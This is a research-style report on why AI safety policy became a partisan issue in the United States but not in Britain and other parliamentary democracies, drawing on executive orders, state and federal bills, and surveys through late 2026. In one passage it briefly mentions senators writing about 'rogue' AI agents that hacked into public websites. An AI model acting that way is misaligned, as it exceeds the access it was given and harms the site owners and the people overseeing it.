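# Why AI safety policy polarized in the United States but not in parliamentary democracies

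## The contrast to be explained and how to test explanations

AI safety policy consists of government measures against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as testing, incident reporting, licensing and limits on development. Between 2023 and 2026 it became a partisan issue in the United States. In Britain, Canada, Australia and much of Europe, the main parties did not organise against each other over it, though they often did little about it.

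Two decisions show the contrast. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he succeeded Biden. In Britain, a Conservative government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (Thian, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. It renamed it the AI Security Institute, but the minister in charge said that its work "won't change", according to the UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

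The contrast between these two cases is weaker than it looks. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and the climate but does not mention AI. The Republican platform of 2024 had singled out the AI order for repeal, so the revocation was deliberate, but a revocation made as part of a bulk repeal is only weak evidence about AI in particular. Trump's government also kept its own AI institute, under a new name.

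### Terms

Many writers use "AI safety" more widely than this. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, includes medical software that works less well for ethnic minorities. *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, includes hiring systems that penalise women's résumés. The narrow sense excludes these, along with faked intimate images and most rules on children's chatbots. American politicians have agreed fairly easily about children's chatbots and faked intimate images but have quarrelled about bias, so the amount of polarization found under a loose definition would depend heavily on which issues were counted.

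California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is a clear case of safety policy in the narrow sense. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

An issue shows partisan polarization when a person's party strongly predicts their position on it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Knowing a senator's party did not help predict their vote, whereas it would have predicted every vote if all Republicans had voted to keep the ban and all Democrats to strip it.

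The usual measure of polarization is the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' members or voters who take the same position. For example, if 80% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans wanted mandatory testing, the gap would be 25 points, even though majorities of both parties supported testing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, found a similar pattern among local officials. Republicans were consistently less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but by 2023 most Republicans also supported it.

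Elite polarization is division among politicians, and mass polarization is division among voters. Either can change without the other. Politicians may split first and then send party cues, the signals supporters use to form an opinion on a subject they have not thought much about. Politicians may also split over something on which their voters largely agree, and there is some sign of this with AI. In the cross-national survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people tended to prefer safety to innovation and public authority to self-regulation, and American policy fitted those preferences worst, even among the American respondents.

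In a presidential system, voters choose the chief executive separately from the legislature, and the executive does not need the legislature's confidence to stay in office. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that from January 2027 Trump will face a Congress in which his opponents control both chambers, but he will still be president, with a veto over any federal AI law. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office only while it has the legislature's confidence. A British prime minister who lost a confidence vote would have to resign or call an election. France mixes the two systems, and the European Union fits neither description well.

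### Disagreement, shared inaction and indifference

A small party gap can mean that the parties agree on strong rules, agree to do little, or do not care yet.

In September 2026, politicians in Washington openly disagreed about AI safety. Trump dismissed new safety warnings, while Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). But the disagreement did not divide neatly by party. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with a Democrat on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

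Britain may be a case of shared inaction. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by October 2026 the government had introduced no such law, according to Rough. If the opposition is not pressing for one either, the gap between the parties is small, with little policy in place.

The best-documented case of indifference is American. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when members introduced nearly 150 AI bills, some of which won solid support from both parties. They attribute this support to the newness of AI, which had no settled coalitions, party cues or obvious institutional home. Agreement narrowed once AI became linked to issues that one party already owned, lobbyists organised, and proposals moved from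 soft measures to harder ones. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they approached (about 2%) answered their survey, but their case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois support the same conclusions.

This complicates any comparison between countries, because if Australian or Canadian parties in 2026 are roughly where Idaho's were in 2020, the United States may just have polarized earlier.

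### American events, 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signed the executive order on AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revoked it.
- **February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, and not "hand-wringing about safety", would decide who wins in AI, as the German Marshall Fund recalls.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
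- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws.
- **July 2025:** Trump's AI Action Plan promised fewer regulatory obstacles, and also directed the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.
- **September 2025:** California's Democratic governor signed the frontier AI law; New York followed in December with a near copy.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
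- **20 March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, according to Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their strongest models for federal review before release.
- **June 2026:** A Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a joint draft of a national AI law with preemption in it, as the legal foundation WLF (2026) noted.
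- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on policing themselves, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026), in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, reported.

The order of June 2026 complicates the idea that Trump simply reversed earlier policy. He signed it after Anthropic had limited the release of a model that was alarmingly good at exploiting software flaws. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likened the order's structure to the requirement Trump had cancelled 17 months earlier, but companies may decline the new review. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause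 that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. By mid-2026, then, even Trump's White House wanted the government to examine frontier models, though it still opposed forcing companies to take part.

### Seven explanations

Each of the proposed causes below would leave traces, and for each there is something that one should not find if it is right.

| Proposed cause | How it would divide the parties | What would count against it |
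|---|---|---|
| Presidential government | A president can make AI policy by order, and a successor can cancel it the same way. Each party comes to treat the policy as one president's property. | Presidential democracies whose parties agree on AI safety, or parliamentary ones whose parties split. |
| Party discipline (leaders' ability to make their legislators vote together) | Leaders in parliamentary systems can settle the question privately and keep it off the agenda. American leaders cannot stop ambitious members from making a quarrel of it. | A split that began with American party leaders and not with individual members. |
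| Campaign money and the tech industry's alliances | AI companies and investors spend heavily on American elections and ally themselves mainly with one party. That party resists rules and the other runs against the industry. | Money that pulls equally on both parties, or party positions that are older than the money. |
| Chatbot bias | Republicans came to regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing censorship of chatbots. The suspicion then spread to rules about catastrophic risk. | Republicans who dislike bias rules but back catastrophic-risk testing as readily as Democrats do. |
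| Partisan media | Conservative and liberal Americans follow different outlets, which present AI differently. The audiences drift apart and politicians follow them. | An equally partisan press in a country whose parties have not split. |
| The race with China | Politicians present AI as a matter of national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified (scholars call this securitization). Safety rules then look like a gift to the rival, and one party believes it more than the other. | Equal talk of the race in both American parties, or strong talk of it in countries whose parties agree. |
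| Hosting the industry | Most of the companies that frontier rules would bind are American. American parties fight over costs and jobs at home, while parties elsewhere regulate other people's companies. | The same split in a country with hardly any frontier developers. |

The last row, on hosting AI companies, is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with constitutions or political culture. The heads of the companies sat around one table with the president at the signing of the September accord. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and France has Mistral, but no other democratic leader could assemble a comparable group from companies at home, and none has as much to gain or lose from pleasing company heads. The effect of hosting is also hard to separate from the effect of money, since the companies with the most at stake are well placed to pay for campaigns.

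*Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven 2026), an opinion piece by the director of the research institute Data & Society, argues that Republicans and Democrats both habitually give in to the industry. If that is right, industry money would explain weak laws, but it would explain a gap between the parties only if it influenced one more than the other.

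### Four tests

One test of an explanation is whether the proposed cause came before the polarization. In 2022, Republican local officials already supported AI regulation less than their Democratic counterparts did. Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), was formed only in 2025. Its money cannot have started that gap, though it may have widened it or extended it from AI regulation in general to frontier AI. The 99–1 vote does not show when the split in Congress began, because a senator could have voted that way out of concern for states' rights without having any view on AI safety.

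**Direction.** The cause should be stronger in the United States than in countries without the split. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, describes the governance of online content as less politicized in Germany, which fits the chatbot-bias explanation. The British case is less clear. When Labour renamed its institute, it also announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This exclusion may have kept an American dispute out of British politics, or it may have been a courtesy to Washington, days after Vance's speech in Paris.

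**Differences inside the United States.** Voters in every state elect the governor separately from the legislature, so each state is a small presidential system, but the states differ in how they handle AI. An Illinois AI bill passed almost unanimously in 2026 despite a threat from Trump, according to Fortune (2026), and states under both parties, from Idaho to Oregon, restricted chatbots that year. On frontier AI specifically, the German Marshall Fund counted nine state transparency bills: four from Democrats, four from Republicans and one from both. The White House fought one of the Republican bills, which The Next Web described as modest. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that states under Democratic control introduce more AI legislation, which points the other way, but it counted AI bills of every kind. Together, this evidence seems to weigh against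 the idea that separately elected executives are enough to split the parties, though the presidency itself could still do so through the attention it commands.

An explanation needs direct evidence of its **mechanism**. A donation followed by a friendly policy is poor evidence, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Tracing a company's draft into a government document provides better evidence. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated language that became the September accord. That shows influence over the White House, but explaining polarization would also require evidence that the influence moved Republicans away from Democrats.

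Some of these tests are more decisive than others. A cause that appeared after the split cannot explain how it began, but one that fails to explain differences between states may still explain polarization at the national level, where the dispute has been loudest.

### One country against a few

The main limit on any explanation is the small number of cases. The United States differs from Britain, Canada and Australia in its constitution, campaign finance law, media, rivalry with China and AI industry. Because it is the only polarized country in the comparison, each of these differences fits the outcome perfectly, as would many others that nobody has proposed.

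American parties were already unusually hostile to each other, and this difference competes with all those in the table as an explanation. Perhaps the parties would have split over any new issue that became big enough. But that does not easily explain why they did not split on some AI questions. For example, a 2025 law against non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes, had Senate sponsors from both parties, and Trump signed it.

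Adding countries to the comparison helps less than one would hope. European Union members share one AI law, so they are hardly 27 independent cases, and governments everywhere watch what the US government does. Causes may also work only in combination. For example, an industry's close ties to a president matter more where the president can act without the legislature. Comparing American states, or one year with the next, holds more of the background constant.

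The election of November 2026 offers one such comparison. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided many votes, so the change of power had largely other causes. Haven expects the industry to court the Democrats now, and Hashim expects Republicans to defy Trump more readily. If Democrats soften on safety rules as the industry courts them, the money explanation gains support. If Republicans move towards safety rules as Trump's hold on them weakens, he probably caused much of the split.

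## How far American lawmakers have divided: votes, bills and public statements

American lawmakers disagreed about how government should regulate AI before they disagreed much about whether AI was dangerous. The earliest good evidence comes from the states, where legislators voted on AI bills while Congress passed very little.

### State legislators, 2019 to 2022

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 45% supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and the two parties again gave similar answers.

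Democrats and Republicans disagreed on questions about the size of government. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less willing to build up the government's own AI expertise, and they gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

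Some answers do not fit this pattern. Asked about particular uses of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties hardly differed on self-driving vehicles. So they did see different dangers when AI involved a subject they had disagreed about for decades, such as policing.

Jacobson and colleagues name four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party issue: how people define the problem, the policy tool they propose, the groups that join the debate, and the established policy area, or "subsystem", that the issue falls into. A subsystem is the set of committees, lobbies and familiar arguments around a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. A bill's supporters can sometimes choose the subsystem most favorable to it, which Jacobson and colleagues call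 subsystem shopping.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment tools shows how a sponsor can avoid the triggers of polarization. Courts use this software to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version of the bill required proof that the tools were free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that the tools considered nationality at all, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys argued that cash bail was the real injustice and that the bill would delay bail reform. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement and argued that people should at least be able to "see inside the black box". The amended bill opened the tools' documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

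The new definition of the problem was only one reason for the unanimous vote. Removing the disputed clause also helped, as did a business interest. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had helped draft the bill, and its members lose business when courts release people without bail. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

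In Colorado, similar bills a year apart had different outcomes. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill on the use of AI in pricing insurance. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, although it only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, with no enforcement.

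In 2022 the legislature took up a facial recognition bill that temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring new systems and set interim rules for existing ones. It was arguably tougher than the insurance bill, yet it won Republican votes, including those of some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. The police were divided, and the state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause. Colorado Republicans evidently accepted some strong rules, but objected when an organised industry subject to the rule objected and when the argument was about racial discrimination.

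In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews passed with support from both parties. But in 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race.

These findings have limits. The survey's response rate was very low, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators. The case studies may overstate how common agreement was, because they cover only enacted bills and so exclude any that died because the parties disagreed. None of the four laws dealt with frontier AI or catastrophic harm. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to prevent a stronger one.

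### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Larger samples of county, city and township officials show a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of 524 officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI, a gap of 32 points. A year later, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed, halving the gap to 16 points.

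This narrowing is uncertain because the two surveys had different respondents, and the change in the gap between the parties was not significant in the study's statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics. Still, the results provide no evidence that ChatGPT's arrival drove the parties apart.

In the same model, Republicans were about 0.7 points less favourable than Democrats to government regulation in general, on a five-point scale of agreement, and about 0.6 points less favourable to rules ensuring that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The parties did not differ significantly on most questions about AI's effects. Where they did, Republicans expected slightly worse effects on physical health and quality of life. In 2022 and 2023, then, Republicans were less keen on regulation even though they were at least as worried as Democrats about what AI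 would do.

### Members of Congress in 2026

Republicans and Democrats in Congress at first cooperated on AI. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 endorsed its recommendations. But when the Washington news outlet NOTUS tried to sort members of Congress by their attitude to AI in June 2026, their views largely followed party lines.

The reporter, Anusha Mathur, collected public statements and bills and found enough to classify 256 of the 535 members of Congress as generally positive towards AI, generally critical, or mixed. Of those, she classified nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's typical position, so at most 17 of the 118 Republicans were critical.

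Mathur emailed every member to check the ratings. Staff for about a dozen Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and she moved those members to "mixed". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "very positive". The replies suggest that in mid-2026 Republicans were more comfortable being seen as the party for AI than Democrats were being seen as the party against it.

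The categories do not measure views on AI safety. A member could count as critical for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws or for worrying about privacy, and as positive for wanting faster building permits for data centres. Someone who wanted both data centres and mandatory testing of frontier models would be hard to place. The categories also leave out more than half of Congress, and the members who speak about AI may be those with the firmest views.

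*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, addresses catastrophic risk more directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. One language model searched for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second scored the statements on how seriously they took AGI, how much concern they showed about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The post then compares these scores with a standard measure of each member's ideology.

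Few lawmakers took AGI seriously, with no visible difference between the parties. Most lawmakers also showed little concern about a threat to humanity, but the most concerned were mostly Democrats.

The post names 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Judging by its descriptions, ten of the eleven on the Democratic side showed at least some concern about safety. On the most generous count, four of the Republicans did, including Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Most of the other six worried only about losing a race to China.

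This is the best evidence that some members disagree about the danger itself, but it is weak. The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy, and 151 members had too few statements to score. As one reader with experience of policy work objected, public statements are an uncertain guide to votes, because a member can voice concern and then oppose every bill. The classifications also go out of date quickly. The post describes the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin as worried mainly about China, but by December 2026 she was calling for a pause and comparing AI to nuclear power, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

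### How the party gap changes with the question

The table below gives the party gap for each of these results.

| Group and date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
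| Local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Members of Congress, June 2026 | Generally critical of AI | nearly 60% | under 15% | about 45 points |

The first two rows make the best comparison because the same legislators answered both questions at the same time. They differed by 6 points on whether the risks were serious and by 29 points on what form government action should take.

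Even this comparison is uncertain, because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If all of them answered both questions, chance could shift either gap by about 17 points. The gap on risk could then be between zero and a little over 20 points, and the gap on regulation between about 12 and 46. The gap on regulation is almost certainly real, but the two ranges overlap, so this survey cannot prove that it is larger than the gap on risk. The much larger sample of local officials supports that conclusion, since they also differed more over policy than over AI's effects.

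The rows are not comparable enough to show a trend in the last column, where the gap falls to 16 points in 2023 and then triples. The first four rows come from surveys, while the last comes from a reporter's judgement of what politicians said in public, where they have reason to please their supporters and the president. The surveys also asked different questions of officials in different offices. State legislators in 2021 chose between kinds of oversight, while county officials in 2023 said whether they agreed that there should be any regulation. The first row concerns social and ethical risks, which need not include catastrophe. The table does support the weaker claim that the parties already differed substantially over regulation by 2022, so Trump's return to office in 2025 cannot have started that difference.

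### The fight over state laws

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is weaker evidence against polarization than it looks, because the ban came from House Republicans. According to NOTUS, it drew so much criticism after leaving the House that Republican senators had almost no choice but to reject it. The vote shows that Republicans would not defend a blanket ten-year ban with nothing to replace the state laws, though many of them still wanted preemption in some form.

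Republican-led states had their own laws to protect. Idaho had its 2019 law, and the Republican legislatures of Texas and Arizona passed laws on AI in policing in 2023, as did Minnesota under Democratic control. By 2026, Republicans had also sponsored several of the state bills on frontier AI. The frontier laws of California and New York are weaker evidence of how the parties behave, because Democrats hold large majorities in both states and could have passed those laws even if Republicans opposed them.

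In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a joint House draft that offered federal rules in exchange for preempting, or overriding, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opposition began in Trahan's own party on the day of the draft's release, when the House Democrats' commission on AI said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The main federation of American trade unions and the ACLU opposed the preemption clause. Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, supported preemption but wanted another Republican's committee to write the law.

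Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill's requirements include independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, and it would set a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

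Neither party took a consistent view of federal power in this dispute. Republicans who disliked regulation wanted the federal government to overrule the states, while Democrats who wanted a strong federal regulator defended the states' freedom to set stricter rules. Each party seems to have favoured the level of government more likely to produce the rules it wanted.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

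Bipartisan efforts multiplied in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within a few years. Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was drafting a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

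Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the senators were considering requiring companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz and Thune were at least willing to discuss much stricter measures than most Republican state legislators had preferred five years earlier.

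Within days, senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. In a letter of 16 September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders to set binding government standards and not to override stronger state laws. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement.

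Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were demanding a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu were promoting a bill to make companies build in an off switch that a human could use.

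However, shared sponsorship is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because most Senate bills need 60 votes, as Solender points out, and sponsors who hope to pass one have to find partners in the other party. A better measure is whether party leaders let such bills come to a vote, and in 2026 they mostly did not. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would take no action on AI before the election and warned against smothering innovation.

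### The bills pending in December 2026

After the Democrats' victory in November, the proposals became stricter and lost most of their Republican sponsors. The last three rows of the table below are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Leading Democrats | Leading Republicans | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal evaluation bill (vote sought September 2026) | Blumenthal | Hawley | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
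| FRONTIER Act, first version (July 2026) | Trahan | Obernolte, Franklin | Audits, incident reports and one national standard |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Klobuchar | Cruz, Thune | Duty to take precautions, power to block models, override of state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (December 2026) | Beyer, Jacobs | Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, power to block models |
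| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Schiff | None | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (December 2026) | Trahan | None | Independent evaluation and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. This change may also explain the lack of Republican sponsors. The summer's compromise would have given Democrats federal rules and Republicans preemption. Once Democrats expected to control both chambers, they had less reason to accept preemption, and without it Republicans had less reason to sign on. Trahan has said that she is still talking to Obernolte, but he is not a sponsor of the revised bill.

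Democrats had begun to draft more plans on their own before the election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered two from October, a House draft to make it easier to sue AI developers and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks. But they were not united. Senator Mark Warner had earlier called a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

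Some Republicans continued to dissent after the election, for different reasons. Moran joined two Democrats in founding a House caucus on AI safety, and he has argued that safeguards would help Republicans win in 2028. Hawley's objections are more fundamental. He has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and he wants to ban chatbots for minors. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, also distrusts the regulators. He complained that technology executives write the laws meant to restrain them, and he doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it". These members could vote together on a particular bill, but they are not a Republican faction with a common programme.

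### What the parties disagree about

The oldest and best-documented disagreement is over whether government should set binding rules and build up the means to enforce them. It was already large among state legislators in 2021 and local officials in 2022. Republican members of Congress described it the same way in 2026. Troy Downing of Montana told NOTUS that the other side wanted "a heavier hand in regulation" and that he wanted a more permissive approach. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation.

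Loyalty to Trump probably hardened this difference into a party position. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner has a partisan reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also described the president as influential, calling him the strongest voice on AI leadership. In September 2026, while members of his party were negotiating over catastrophic risk, Trump wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus that month to his continued opposition to regulation.

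Trump's conduct suggests that principle is not the only reason Republicans resist government power over AI companies. In June he spoke favourably of federal stakes in these companies, days after Sanders had proposed that the government take half of each major firm. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing system in Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If Republicans in Congress accept such controls from Trump but reject them in a Democrat's bill, loyalty explains more of the split than beliefs about regulation do.

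The parties disagree least about whether the danger exists. Trump's "hoax" post put him at odds with Cruz and Thune as well as with the Democrats. But politicians in both parties who speak of serious risk do not always mean the same one. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, which people might use AI to create, while Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about "rogue" AI agents that had hacked into public websites. A senator worried only about biological and nuclear threats could support testing AI for weapons knowledge but see no need for the limits on AI development that Sanders wants.

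## What surveys and experiments show about voters

American politicians may have divided over AI because their voters had already divided. If so, polls should show a party gap among voters that came before the split in Congress and was wide enough to make it risky for politicians to cooperate with the other party. Voters in Britain or Canada should also be less divided than Americans.

### American polls in 2026

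The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In it, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. Only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 adults conducted on 19–23 March, in which 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, a gap of 29 points.

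Both questions were about "the government", which Trump led in March 2026. Opinions of the president probably account for part of the gap, because Republicans became more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI after he took office. Kasperowicz's *Regulate AI?* reported that during Biden's presidency, Republicans were far more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI well. By June 2025, 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats thought it could, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers debate AI regulation in Trump's spending bill*. Even so, most Republicans in both 2026 surveys wanted more regulation than Trump had provided.

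The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* cover more specific proposals. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026. It favours a cautious approach to AI, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted, so it has an interest in finding support for rules.

| Pollster | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
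| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Support the federal safety testing already under way | 56% | 65% | 9 points (Republicans higher) |
| Same poll | Support a formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | 2 points (Republicans higher) |
| Same poll | Prefer government-led to company-led safety standards | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
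| Same poll | Prefer required to voluntary review of advanced models | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Same poll | Prefer a formal review, like that for new drugs, to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 points |

When the same people answered one questionnaire, Republican support was 9 points higher than Democratic support on one question and 12 points lower on another. Republican support matched or exceeded Democratic support on the two questions that mentioned what Trump's government was doing or considering. Perhaps Republicans like safety testing more, and Democrats like it less, when it comes from Trump.

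But the institute did not randomly vary the wording, and the questions differed in other ways. For example, the one on existing tests mentioned critics who feared government influence over private companies. The Republican lead on that question also almost disappears when respondents are grouped by their 2024 vote, with 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters supporting the tests. Support for the drug-style review was 16 points higher among Harris voters. So wording can apparently change the gap by 15 points or more, but this poll cannot show that Trump's involvement was the reason.

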